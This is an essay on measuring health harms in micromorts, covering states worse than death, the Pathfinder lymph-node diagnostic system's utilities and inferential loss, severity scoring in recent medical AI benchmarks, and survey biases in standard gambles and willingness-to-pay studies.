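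In *A new method for valuing health*, 76 people had to choose between ten years in poor health and immediate death. Eighteen never chose death, and 14 of those could think of no health problem that would change their minds. The other four described states associated with cancer, vegetative states and locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed. According to *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments*, even physicians have rated a permanent vegetative state as worse than death in several studies. *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016) notes that a significant minority of people, and sometimes a majority, say the same of severe dementia. Howard relies on a choice that an unconscious person can't make and that someone with severe dementia may no longer be able to make.

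The evidence supports his floor of zero better for states in which people can still decide. The public, however, often rates severe illness below death. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) used the time trade-off in interviews with 1,200 adults to value states described by a standard health questionnaire, and the worst state scored −0.567. ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* reports that NICE, which assesses medicines for the National Health Service, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt these values.

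People who are ill tend to rate their lives much higher. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed 6,611 Swedes aged 65 and over by post. Under an older set of British values, 115 of them counted as living in states worse than death. About 45 percent of those people said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15 percent were very dissatisfied with their lives. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, describes another study in which about 45,000 Swedes valued their own current health, and even the worst state had a value of 0.34.

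These surveys miss people who are too ill to answer, and anyone who found life unbearable and has already died. Respondents who say they are fairly happy also haven't directly said whether they prefer their life to death. Even so, their answers are hard to reconcile with the belief that nearly everyone in these states would be better off dead.

Seriously ill people can still fear getting worse. The doctor Emily Rubin and colleagues asked 180 hospital patients to compare different states with death. The Penn Gazette describes the patients as aged 60 or older with advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. Slightly more than half rated incontinence as equal to or worse than death, and many said the same of being confined to bed, always confused or dependent on a breathing machine. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, Rubin warns against taking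 the answers literally, because most of the patients were not in the states they were judging and a question about one symptom draws attention away from the rest of a person's life. Even taken literally, the answers would support a weight of zero only for patients who rated a state as equal to death.

This gap between imagination and experience also affects ordinary weights. A healthy person who gives blindness a weight of 0.3 will pay $1.70 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of it, if they otherwise resemble Howard's man. If they would rate it at 0.5 after living with it, $0.93 would have been enough. *Health state utilities associated with X-linked retinitis pigmentosa (XLRP)*, a study of an inherited eye disease, found an average weight of 0.271 for blindness, close to Howard's 0.3. But 16.3 percent of the participants rated blindness as worse than death, and others must have rated it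 well above the average, so a patient who uses the average may be using a number that fits almost nobody.

Averages of negative values are even harder to interpret, because people seem to differ over where life stops being worth living. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, suggest that each person has a threshold of severity beyond which they consider a state worse than death. A more severe state crosses more people's thresholds, and those whose thresholds it only just crosses give it values slightly below zero. The average of the negative values can therefore stay much the same even if everyone considers the more severe state worse.

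The time a person has left may matter too. Howard assumed that a weight does not depend on the length of life remaining, though he said that changing this assumption would be only modestly difficult. In *Does context matter?*, British respondents judged 12.2 percent of health states to be worse than death when given no further context, and 24.6 percent when they imagined having three months to live with limited support. The rise can't be attributed to time alone, because the scenario also changed the level of support. Still, a weight chosen at 25 may no longer apply when someone is considering a dangerous operation near the end of life.

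Schneider accepts that individuals may judge a state to be worse than death for themselves, but objects to health services using the public's negative values. Under those values, a treatment that extended the life of a patient in such a state would count as a loss, even if it cost nothing extra and the patient badly wanted it. Schneider would therefore give every additional year of life a value of at least zero. Howard's premise leads to much the same conclusion about officials, since under it they may not decide for someone else that life is not worth living. It still allows people to use negative values in their own decisions.

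The micromort scale can include such values if the person answers a different question. The magic pill is no use for a state worse than death, because the person would take a pill that was certain to kill. They can instead compare immediate, painless death with a gamble that brings full health with probability *q* and the dreaded state otherwise. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, indifference means that

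0 = q + (1 − q) × u, or u = −q/(1 − q).

The death-equivalent, 1 − *u*, is then 1/(1 − *q*). If the person is indifferent when *q* is 0.2, the state has a death-equivalent of 1.25, or 1,250,000 micromorts. A number above 1 can't be a probability of death, but it still measures how bad the state is. A 1-in-100,000 chance of the state is as bad as 12.5 micromorts, whereas Howard's floor of zero would make it 10 micromorts. The difference is small beside the uncertainty in most people's prices. But for someone who would need a 90 percent chance of full health before risking the state, the same small chance is as bad as 100 micromorts, and Howard's floor would understate it tenfold.

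## Pathfinder: scoring a diagnostic system in micromorts

Heckerman used Nathwani's death-equivalents to judge whether a more elaborate version of Pathfinder was worth building. Counting right and wrong diagnoses was not enough, because some mistakes do a patient almost no harm and others are fatal.

Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes, 25 of them benign and the rest cancers. A pathologist examined a slice of tissue under the microscope and entered the features they saw into the program, which calculated a probability for each disease and suggested which feature to look for next. General pathologists needed help with these diagnoses. Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists had to change general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases as much as 65 percent of the time.

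### A utility for each disease and diagnosis

*Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) explains that early versions of Pathfinder chose the next feature as if all diseases were equally serious. To correct this, Nathwani judged how bad it would be to have disease *i* and receive a diagnosis of disease *j*, for every pair of diseases. Each judgment covers the illness, the treatment that follows from the diagnosis, the distress and the expense. It gives a utility, u(i, j), which equals 1 minus the death-equivalent of that situation.

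A diagnosis is a decision in this scheme, because other doctors will base treatment on it. The best diagnosis is the one with the highest expected utility (EU), given the probability of each disease. This may not be the most probable disease. For example, a patient with a 20 percent chance of a dangerous but treatable cancer may do better if doctors treat the cancer.

The two rules rarely led to different results for lymph nodes. In his 1988 study, Heckerman found that choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility saved only 20 micromorts per patient compared with choosing the most likely disease. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95 percent of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and prognosis. The utilities were more useful for judging the program's mistakes than for choosing its diagnoses.

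### Whose preferences to use

A pathologist cares about a diagnosis partly for reasons that the patient does not share. Nathwani liked to tell apart diseases that doctors treat identically, because the distinction helps research into new treatments. Experts also find mistakes embarrassing and worry about lawsuits. Heckerman asked him to ignore all this and imagine that he had the disease himself.

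This removed the professional concerns, but the utilities were still those of one man, who was healthy and valued a micromort at $20. Ideally the program would use each patient's own utilities, but collecting them for every case would take far too long. Heckerman and colleagues found that replacing one patient's utilities with another's could significantly change the recommended diagnosis. They therefore had Pathfinder show its users the probabilities without recommending a diagnosis, and left the decision to the doctors and the patient.

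Pathfinder's advice about what to examine next was much less sensitive to the utilities. In an informal comparison, the advice was often similar even with a crude table that gave a utility of 1 when the disease and the diagnosis were both benign or both malignant, and 0 otherwise. So the program could use Nathwani's utilities for this purpose. It converted the cost of each test from dollars to probability of death and recommended a test only if its expected benefit exceeded that cost. At $20 per micromort, for example, a $200 test would have to reduce the patient's expected harm by more than 10 micromorts.

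### From 3,600 judgements to fewer than 260

With about 60 diseases, there are 60 × 60, or 3,600, combinations of disease and diagnosis. Judging them would take 300 hours, even at five minutes each.

Nathwani first grouped diseases that had the same treatment and prognosis, since confusing them would make no difference to a patient. In the 1988 study, for instance, all nine types of Hodgkin's disease formed one group. The 60 diseases fell into 36 groups, which left 36 × 36, or 1,296, combinations.

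He and Heckerman then split many of the outcomes into parts: the harm of the disease when treated correctly, the harm of delayed treatment, and the harm of unnecessary treatment. If a doctor mistakes a cancer for an infection, for example, the patient suffers the harms of the cancer, the delay and the unnecessary antibiotics. Once Nathwani had valued a course of antibiotics, he could use the same number wherever a mistake led to one. This avoided more than 80 percent of the remaining judgements, leaving fewer than 260. The whole table took about 60 hours.

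Splitting outcomes this way assumes that each part does the same harm in every combination. This assumption is reasonable for antibiotics but less certain for surgery or chemotherapy, which may be harder on someone who already has another illness.

### Inferential loss

Heckerman measured the cost of a mistake by comparing two diagnoses. One is the best diagnosis according to the program's probabilities. The other is the best according to a reference set of probabilities, which he treated as correct. The inferential loss is the expected utility that the patient loses by receiving the program's diagnosis:

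IL = EU(reference diagnosis) − EU(program's diagnosis)

Both terms use the reference probabilities. The loss is zero when the diagnoses are the same, and it is never negative, because no diagnosis can beat the reference diagnosis under those probabilities.

Suppose that only two diseases are possible and that a patient's death-equivalents, in micromorts, are as follows. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

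| True disease | Diagnosis: Hodgkin's | Diagnosis: mononucleosis |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin's | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Mononucleosis | 71,000 | 1,000 |

Missing Hodgkin's disease adds 700,000 micromorts, and treating a patient who doesn't have it adds 70,000. The patient should therefore be treated for Hodgkin's if the probability of having it is above 70,000/770,000, or 1 in 11.

Let the reference probability of Hodgkin's be 0.2. The expected harm of each diagnosis is

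Hodgkin's: 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 71,000 = 76,800 micromorts

mononucleosis: 0.2 × 800,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 160,800 micromorts

so Hodgkin's is the better diagnosis. If a program gives Hodgkin's a probability of 0.05, its best diagnosis is mononucleosis, and the inferential loss is 160,800 − 76,800, or 84,000 micromorts. But if the program gives Hodgkin's a probability of 0.95, the loss is zero. That probability is much further from 0.2, but it leads to the same treatment.

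Errors close to the threshold cause smaller losses. If the reference probability is 0.10 and the program's is 0.08, the diagnoses differ, but the loss is only 7,000 micromorts because the two choices are almost equally good.

### The 53 cases

Heckerman used inferential loss to compare two versions of Pathfinder. The simpler version assumed that, once the disease is known, each feature is independent of the others. This is false for lymph nodes. In some diseases, for example, a node with abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) is much more likely to have damaged sinuses, the channels between them. The simpler version counted the two features as separate pieces of evidence and so gave them too much weight. The fuller version accounted for such connections and needed about 40 more hours of work.

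The test used 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, so they were probably harder than average. A community pathologist, Doyen Nguyen, examined the slides and entered the same features into both versions. She had recently trained with Nathwani and knew most of the program's terms, but she was less expert than he was. Nathwani then read her list of features, without looking at the tissue, and gave his own probabilities for the diseases, which served as the reference.

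Heckerman and Nathwani had two reasons for not using the patient's true disease as the reference. The first was chance. If the evidence supports a 70 percent chance of Hodgkin's disease, a program that gives exactly 70 percent is right even if the patient turns out to have mononucleosis. With enough cases, such bad luck would even out. The more serious problem was that non-specialists misread slides. In a separate study that used the true disease as the reference, these misreadings completely hid the difference between the two versions.

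The 53 cases therefore tested how well each version reasoned from a given list of features, not how often patients would get the right diagnosis. The separate study suggests that a hospital might find it hard to detect any benefit from the fuller version.

Nathwani also rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 for how well they matched his beliefs, without knowing which version had produced them. The table gives the averages and six of the cases Heckerman lists in his book.

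| Case | Rating: simpler | Rating: fuller | Loss in micromorts: simpler | Loss in micromorts: fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1102 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 11,358 | 0 |
| 1024 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 3,269 | 0 |
| 1084 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 3,269 | 0 |
| 1113 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 752 |
| 1072 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1078 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all 53 | 7.99 | 8.94 | 340 | 16 |
| Standard deviation | 2.32 | 1.51 | 1,684 | 104 |

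The simpler version reached the reference diagnosis in 47 cases and the fuller one in 50. The fuller version saved each patient an average of 324 micromorts, worth about $6,500 at Nathwani's $20 per micromort. Heckerman and Nathwani round this to $6,000. If their combined time was worth $400 an hour, the 40 extra hours cost $16,000 and would pay for themselves after three cases. Heckerman's book adds the 60 hours spent on the utilities, which raises the number of cases to seven.

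The loss in case 1102 is too large to price in this way. But before diagnosis, patients don't know whether theirs will be one of the bad cases. For them, using the simpler version adds an average risk of about 324 micromorts, which is inside the safety region.

The $6,000 also depends on Nathwani's price for a micromort. Halving that price would halve the dollar value of any loss he had judged with the magic pill. Losses he had judged in money would not change, because the same price is used to convert them to micromorts and back to dollars.

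### What the ratings missed

In case 1072, Nathwani rated the simpler version 1 out of 10 and the fuller version 10. He thought the simpler version's probabilities were badly wrong, but the patient would have lost nothing with either version's diagnosis. In case 1024, he rated them 8.5 and 10, but the simpler version's mistake was as bad for the patient as a 1-in-300 chance of death. The ratings fit the outcomes worst in case 1113, where only the version that Nathwani much preferred did harm.

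The 1988 study, which compared three ways of combining the same evidence, had a similar result. Nathwani rated one method 8.52 on average and another 7.33, but both had the same average loss. He rated the third 0.03, and its average loss was about 10,000 micromorts higher, which is as bad as an extra 1-in-100 chance of death. The near-zero rating shows that he disliked the method, but not that using it would be as dangerous as a serious operation.

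Ratings are still useful. Nathwani needed less than a minute per case for them in the 1988 study, and they can reveal faults that are harmless in one set of cases but might not be in another. Heckerman also used them to decide where to look for the causes of the improvement. In 12 cases the fuller version's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points, and in eight of these its treatment of connected features had helped. In five of the eight, the benefit was indirect, because Nathwani had given better probabilities for one feature when he could first specify another.

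### How strong the evidence is

Three cases (1102, 1024 and 1084) account for almost the whole difference between the versions. They contributed 17,896 of the simpler version's total loss of 18,019 micromorts. Without case 1102, the average saving would fall from 324 to 112 micromorts, which are worth about $2,200. With all three removed, the simpler version would do better, with an average loss of about 2 micromorts against 17 for the other version.

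There is no reason to discard these cases, since rare and costly mistakes are what the measure is meant to catch. But 53 cases are too few to show how often such mistakes happen. Heckerman and Nathwani report a significance level of 0.08 for the difference in losses, compared with 0.007 for the ratings. (The 1989 report gives 0.07 for the losses.)

The published losses allow a simple check of this figure. The versions' losses differ in only nine cases. If chance alone had decided which version had which loss in each of these cases, there would be 512 equally likely patterns. Of these, 43 (8 percent) would favour the fuller version by at least as much as the real results did, and another 8 percent would favour the simpler version by at least as much. This is weak evidence that the fuller version was better, and the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

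Another weakness is that Nathwani supplied the program's medical knowledge, the utilities, the reference probabilities and the ratings. If he was wrong about a disease, both versions would probably repeat his error, which would match the reference and be counted as correct. This matters less for comparing the versions, since both drew on his knowledge. But he had learned more by the time he worked on the fuller version, and Heckerman found that this contributed to its higher ratings in two cases.

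The results also apply a healthy man's price per micromort to patients who are ill.

Heckerman and Nathwani claimed "strong evidence" that the fuller version was at least as accurate as Nathwani. Its average loss was 16 micromorts, while his was zero by definition. A statistical test gave a 12.5 percent probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. They added that the study could not detect cases in which the program outperformed him.

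That last point is fair, but the test does not support the claim. The program had a loss in three cases and Nathwani in none. If chance alone had assigned those losses, all three would have gone to the program 12.5 percent of the time, whatever their size. The figure would have been the same for three losses of 100,000 micromorts each. To show equality, a study would have to state beforehand how large an average loss is acceptable, then use enough cases to rule out anything larger.

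Many more than 53 cases would probably be needed. Suppose the fuller version made a 10,000-micromort mistake in one case in 50. Its average loss would be at least 200 micromorts, but a sample of 53 cases would contain no such mistake about a third of the time.

### Severity in recent tests

Researchers who test medical AI still have to decide how much worse one mistake is than another. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three doctors independently rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9, according to whether the benefits outweighed the harms. A system makes an error if it recommends a harmful action or leaves out a valuable one. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

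One study tested 20 language models and four AI tools designed for doctors. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test.

Using several specialists avoids Pathfinder's reliance on one man, and the raters largely agreed with one another, but the weights are cruder than Pathfinder's. The overall score counts mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of systems stayed stable under them, and did not ask patients how they would compare the harms. With these weights, 25 mild errors are worse than one severe error. But if needless antibiotics are a mild harm at 5 micromorts and a missed cancer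 is a severe one at 700,000, the cancer is as bad as 140,000 courses of antibiotics. The score may rank systems sensibly, but we can't use it to judge whether avoiding one severe error is worth causing a given number of mild ones.

A scale with a fixed number of points has the same problem. *ClinDEF* (2025), a test of clinical reasoning in language models, awards up to 30 points for a diagnosis. Mistaking an inflamed gallbladder for gastritis earns 10 to 15 points. Mistaking a tear in the aorta, which can kill within hours, for a strained muscle earns 0 to 4. A model therefore loses at most twice as many points for the second mistake as for the first.

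Another approach is to tell the system how much worse one mistake is than another and see whether its answers change accordingly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four language models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. The instructions stated how many times worse it was to miss a future case than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse. The worse a missed case was said to be relative to a false alarm, the more often a model should have answered "high".

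Liu and colleagues tried three wordings with each model, and the answers moved the right way on both sides in only two of the 12 combinations. Both were larger models given the original wording, and neither succeeded when the instruction was rephrased. The models were from 2024 and had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so newer systems may do much better. When no costs were stated, all four models still had to choose a cutoff between high and low risk, and each labeled more than half of the women who did not develop diabetes as high risk.

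## Whether people's answers fit the scale

Heckerman could put antibiotics and Hodgkin's disease on one scale because he assumed Nathwani's preferences obeyed expected utility theory. People whose preferences obey the theory will accept some tiny risk of death to escape any harm they would pay to escape. They will pay about twice as much to remove a small risk if it is twice as large, and they will ask for about as much money to take on a small risk as they would pay to remove it. Economists and psychologists have tested these predictions on thousands of people, whose answers often contradict them.

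### A pill every day

Most people know what taking pills is like, so a daily pill is a good minor harm to ask about. In March 2014, Robert Hutchins and his colleagues asked 1,000 American adults how bad it would be to take a pill every day to prevent heart disease. About four in five already took at least one pill a day. *Quantifying the utility of taking pills for cardiovascular prevention* reports an average utility of 0.991 from the standard gamble, which is a death-equivalent of 9,000 micromorts.

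The average of 9,000 micromorts to avoid the pill is less strange than it looks, since Heckerman's 5 micromorts for two weeks of antibiotics, repeated for 30 years, would come to 3,900. The problem is how unevenly the answers were spread. Sixty-two percent of the respondents would accept no risk of death to avoid the pill. According to U.S. Pharmacist, another 13 percent would accept a minimal risk, and 9 percent would accept a 10 percent chance of death, or 100,000 micromorts. The answers of that 9 percent are enough to produce the whole average.

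It is hard to believe that one person in eleven would face a 1-in-10 chance of immediate death to avoid swallowing a tablet. Some who gave that answer probably misread the question or didn't think about it for long. The answers of zero are also doubtful, because people take risks of a few in a million for trivial reasons every week. Hutchins told HealthDay's *A Pill a Day?* that he had expected more people to accept odds of one in a million.

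Accepting no risk of death to avoid the pill is consistent if the person doesn't mind taking it, but only 41 percent of respondents would pay nothing to avoid it. The other 59 percent would pay something, while just 38 percent would accept some risk, so at least 21 percent offered money but refused every gamble. No price per micromort fits both of their answers, unless even the smallest risk on offer was too large for them.

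People would pay an average of $1,445 to be free of the pill for life. As with the gamble, a small group had a large effect. I.M. Matters' *Survey finds some patients hate pills more than others* (2015) reports that the 2.8 percent of people who would pay $25,000 contribute $700 of that average.

Hutchins and his colleagues also expressed the payments as an average utility of 0.994, or 6,000 micromorts, which seems to agree fairly well with the gamble. But if $1,445 is as bad as 6,000 micromorts, a micromort is worth about $0.24, compared with the American health department's figure of about $9 at the time. The $0.24 is approximate because the average of people's utilities need not match the utility of their average payment. *Quantifying the Disutility of Taking Pills for Preventing Heart Disease* (Hutchins, Viera and colleagues, 2014), an early report of the same survey, gave an average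 payment of $2,452 and the same utility, which implies about $0.41 per micromort.

At $9 per micromort, $1,445 comes to 160 micromorts. The pill is then 56 times as bad when measured by the gamble as when measured by money. The two methods agree only at a price per micromort far below the prices people give when researchers ask about safety.

The answers were closer together in a survey of 708 health workers in North Carolina, reported in *Quantifying the utility of taking pills for preventing adverse health outcomes* (Hutchins, Pignone and colleagues, 2015). The gamble gave a utility of 0.9967, or 3,300 micromorts, and the payments gave 0.9989, or 1,100 micromorts. The confidence intervals run from 2,100 to 4,600 micromorts for the gamble and from 900 to 1,400 for the payments, so the threefold gap is unlikely to be due to chance in who was surveyed.

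Answers like these affect medical advice. *Cost-Effectiveness of Polygenic Risk Score–Guided Statin Therapy for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, a study of who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs in Singapore, gives healthy people on a daily pill a utility of 0.990, the lowest average from the American survey. That average came from a question about giving up time, which about 70 percent of respondents refused to do. The Singapore model therefore subtracts a hundredth of a year for each year a healthy person takes the pill, which can offset much of the benefit for someone at low risk of a heart attack.

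### Gambling with something milder than death

If death is too grave a stake for a small harm, interviewers can use a milder one. They ask what risk of an illness such as angina a person would accept to be rid of a minor complaint, then what risk of death the person would accept to be rid of angina. Multiplying the two answers expresses the complaint as an equivalent risk of death. Lalonde, Clarke and colleagues (1999), in *Conventional and Chained Standard Gambles in the Assessment of Coronary Heart Disease*, tried this in Montreal on 104 people, some healthy, some on a diet for high cholesterol and some with angina.

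The standard gamble hardly distinguished healthy people from angina patients when the stake was death. On a simple scale from 0 to 100, healthy people rated their own health at 93.7 on average and angina patients rated theirs at 81.0. The gamble gave 94.2 for healthy people and 92.4 for angina patients. The smallest risk the interviewers offered was 1 percent, or 10,000 micromorts, so the method could not have detected a harm as small as that from a course of antibiotics.

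Replacing death with angina, a milder stake, did not help. People should accept a larger risk of angina than of death, but between a third and a half of them gave the same answer in both gambles, and 23 percent became *less* willing to gamble. Suppose that a woman would accept at most a 2 percent risk of death to improve her health, and that angina has a utility of 0.75 for her. Her death-equivalent is 20,000 micromorts. If she also accepts at most a 2 percent risk of angina, the chained answer is 0.02 × 0.25, or 5,000 micromorts. This lower figure makes her health seem four times closer to perfect because she didn't adjust her answer to the milder stake.

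Lalonde and colleagues suggest that some respondents misunderstood the task. They also point to two habits that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found in choices about money. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and they favour a certain outcome over a likely one. In the standard gamble, both habits make respondents less willing to accept the pill or the operation, because they exaggerate the risk of death and would have to give up a guaranteed state of health.

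Let w(p) be the weight that a person gives to a probability *p* of death. They stop gambling when

w(p) = D

where *D* is the death-equivalent they would give if they weighed probabilities correctly. If w(p) is larger than *p*, the answer *p* is smaller than *D*. By Lalonde and colleagues' calculation, Tversky and Kahneman's curve turns a 20 percent risk of dying in surgery into a weight of 36 percent. An analyst who took the answer at face value would record 200,000 micromorts for a condition that should have 360,000. Whether a curve from money gambles applies to health is uncertain, and Lalonde and colleagues say that they did not design their study to find out.

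People's answers also depend on how the interviewer writes the risk. Pinto-Prades, Martinez-Perez and Abellán-Perpiñán (2006), in *The influence of the ratio bias phenomenon*, found that people accept a lower risk of death when it is written as deaths in 1,000 than as deaths in 100. They think people notice the number of deaths and neglect the size of the group. In an experiment they cite, 40 percent of clinicians refused to discharge a psychiatric patient after reading that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, but only 20 percent refused after reading that 2 of every 10 would.

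A micromort is a one-in-a-million risk of death, so a 3 in 100 risk of death is 30,000 micromorts. If this finding also holds for micromorts, a patient will be more afraid of the risk when it is stated as the larger number. It may therefore be safer for analysts to use micromorts in their own notes than in the questions they ask patients.

Some researchers who study minor harms have replaced the gamble with questions about time. *Values for preventing influenza-related morbidity and vaccine adverse events in children* used questions about lost time because its pilot tests suggested that these would be more sensitive. In *Quantifying the impact of taking medicines for primary prevention*, Thompson, Youn and colleagues (2023) also asked British respondents to trade time when comparing a daily pill with a single pill that caused no inconvenience.

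### Payment and the size of the risk

To value small risks in money, Heckerman's method requires that the amount people would pay to remove a risk rise in proportion to the risk. Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children*, tested this in a laboratory with 99 students. The students said what they would pay to remove various chances of losing £75, having a stomach bug or going temporarily blind. Diagrams illustrated each probability. Balmford and colleagues compared only first answers, so that nobody could multiply an earlier figure. The table gives the average payments.

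| Harm | 20 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing £75 | £5.17 | £14.49 | £6.21 | £19.55 |
| Stomach bug | £7.61 | £14.81 | £8.57 | £23.96 |
| Temporary blindness | £16.98 | £40.58 | £29.23 | £57.27 |

A fivefold increase in risk multiplied the payment by between two and a little over three. Students would pay more than twice as much to avoid a 100 in 1,000 risk of losing £75 as to avoid a 1 in 10 risk of losing it, although the two risks are the same.

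The £75 is useful because everyone knows what it is worth. A 20-in-1,000 chance of losing it costs £1.50 on average, and the students offered more than three times that. A 5-in-10 chance costs £37.50, and they offered about half that. They had trouble with the probabilities even when the stake was cash, so difficulty imagining illness can't be the whole problem.

Overweighting would produce this pattern. A person whose small-risk value is *v* would pay roughly v × w(p) to remove a risk *p*, so their price per unit of risk would be

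v × w(p)/p

which rises as the risk shrinks. Fear may have a similar effect. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* argues that when a possible loss stirs strong emotions, people will pay a great deal to avoid it almost regardless of how unlikely it is.

Telephone surveys about health risks have also found that payments rise too little with the size of the risk. Evidence from larger online surveys is more mixed. In one survey, described in Hammitt's *Valuing Health Risks*, about 2,900 Americans said what they would pay for safer food. Tripling the reduction in the risk of food poisoning raised the amount they would pay by only about 77 percent. In a survey about chronic illness, however, doubling the reduction roughly doubled the payment, as theory requires.

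Even when people's answers respond to risk, they may not reflect how bad the outcome would be. In the food survey, the answers implied a value of $6,800 for avoiding one day of mild illness and $12,900 for avoiding a week of severe illness. Hammitt compares these with the $132 and $8,290 expected if the value of a statistical life were $9.3 million and people paid in proportion to the health lost. At $9.30 per micromort, the answers imply that a day with an upset stomach is as bad as 730 micromorts, when the expected figure is about 14.

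Someone asked to price a small chance of illness may offer a few dollars whatever the illness is, and dividing those dollars by a tiny probability turns them into thousands. Heckerman avoided this distortion by asking Nathwani what he would pay to be certain of avoiding antibiotics. But asking for the price of a micromort requires mentioning a small risk, so the micromort price that Heckerman divided by is still distorted.

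The effect can be large. In the food survey, the amount people would pay rose roughly with the square root of the risk. Someone who follows a square-root pattern and would pay $20,000 to remove 1,000 micromorts would pay about $1,400 to remove 5. That is $20 per micromort for the larger risk and about $280 for the smaller one. If they would also pay $100 to avoid antibiotics, the tablets are as bad as 5 micromorts at $20 each, or about a third of a micromort at $280 each.

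By this standard Nathwani did well. The risks in Heckerman's questions covered a fiftyfold range, over which a square-root pattern would have changed Nathwani's price by a factor of seven, but it changed by a factor of two. But he was a doctor helped by an analyst, and he may have worked out some answers from earlier ones, something Balmford and colleagues took care to prevent.

Balmford and colleagues also interviewed 300 parents near Cambridge about the risk of death. When this question came first, parents would pay an average of £441 to cut their own risk of dying over the next ten years by 1 in 1,000, and £448 to cut it by 5 in 1,000. These amounts equal £0.44 and £0.09 per micromort. More than half would pay nothing for the smaller reduction. For the same reductions in a child's risk, parents offered £1,047 and £4,187, which is much closer to proportional.

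The order of the questions mattered too. Parents who had already put a price on the larger reduction for their child offered an average of £2,941 for themselves instead of £448. They seem to have used the number they had just named as a guide to the next one, and an analyst who asks a long series of questions should expect the same effect.

### Buying and selling prices

In Howard's model, people buy and sell small risks at nearly the same price, but the two prices are far apart in experiments. Hammitt summarises his 2014 review with Tuba Tunçel, which covered 337 experiments on many kinds of goods. The selling price averaged 3.3 times the buying price. The ratio was 5.1 for health and safety and 1.6 for lotteries and ordinary private goods.

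The usual explanation for a fivefold gap at small risks is the endowment effect, in which people value something more once they regard it as theirs. They therefore want a lot in return for giving up either their money or their present safety. A lack of money cannot explain the gap, because neither payment would change the person's life much.

Some economists hoped to avoid the problem by using standard gambles instead of payments. Morrison (2000), in *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect*, tested whether it also appears in standard gambles. She asked 28 students to imagine a serious injury, such as losing a leg or becoming deaf, and to find the risk of death at which a risky cure was just as good as living with the injury. She then reversed the question, starting the students with that gamble and asking them to name a guaranteed state of health that was just as good.

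A week later, the students chose between the option that each question had started with and their own answer to it. If they had been indifferent between the two, neither should have been more popular. For paralysis of the arms and legs, 18 students preferred the gamble that they had called equal to the injury, and only three preferred the injury. They had asked for a better gamble than they needed to give up their starting option. Ten of the twelve comparisons showed a clear preference of this kind. The exceptions were the original gambles for deafness and for the lost leg. For the leg, slightly more students chose the injury.

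The sample was 28 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it shifts answers in the same direction as overweighting. Both lead people to name a lower risk of death than they would accept on reflection, which makes their illness look milder than it should.

The gap distorts Heckerman's conversion less than a ratio of 5 might suggest, as long as the analyst doesn't mix questions about paying with questions about accepting money. Heckerman asked what Nathwani would pay to avoid antibiotics and what he would pay to avoid a risk of death. If reluctance to part with money had halved both amounts, the effect would cancel when Heckerman divided one by the other. But if he had divided the $100 payment for antibiotics by the price at which Nathwani would accept a micromort, and that price were five times what Nathwani would pay to avoid one, the tablets would have come to 1 micromort instead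 of 5.

### Chaining money to death

The closest test of the whole conversion comes from the method behind the official British value of safety. In *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998) wanted to avoid asking people to compare money directly with a small risk of death, so they split the comparison into steps that people might find easier. Respondents first say what they would pay to avoid an otherwise certain injury. They then compare that injury with death in a gamble, and the researcher chains the two answers.

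In their version of the gamble, the respondent will die without treatment and chooses between two treatments. Treatment A has a small fixed risk θ (theta) of death, such as 1 in 1,000, and otherwise leaves them with the injury. Treatment B has a risk π of death and otherwise restores full health. The interviewer varies π until the respondent cannot choose between them. Because both treatments might be fatal, a preference for certainty should have less influence than in an ordinary standard gamble.

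Let *D* be the death-equivalent of the injury. With death at a utility of 0 and full health at 1, indifference means that

(1 − θ) × (1 − D) = 1 − π

so that

D = (π − θ)/(1 − θ).

If the person would pay *m* to avoid the injury, the value of a statistical life that their answers imply is

m/D = m × (1 − θ)/(π − θ).

This is Heckerman's conversion backwards, since it starts from the death-equivalent and works out the price of a micromort.

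Balmford and colleagues used the same method with their 300 parents. For an injury with three weeks in hospital, four months of severe pain and permanent pain in the hip, the typical (median) parent would pay £5,000 and accept a risk of death of 25 in 1,000. With θ at 1 in 1,000, these figures give

£5,000 × 0.999/0.024 = £208,000

or about £0.21 per micromort. Working out a value for each parent separately gives a median of £0.27 per micromort and an average of £11.38. If one drops the highest and lowest 5 percent of values, the average falls to £1.29. The choice of summary therefore changes the price by a factor of 40.

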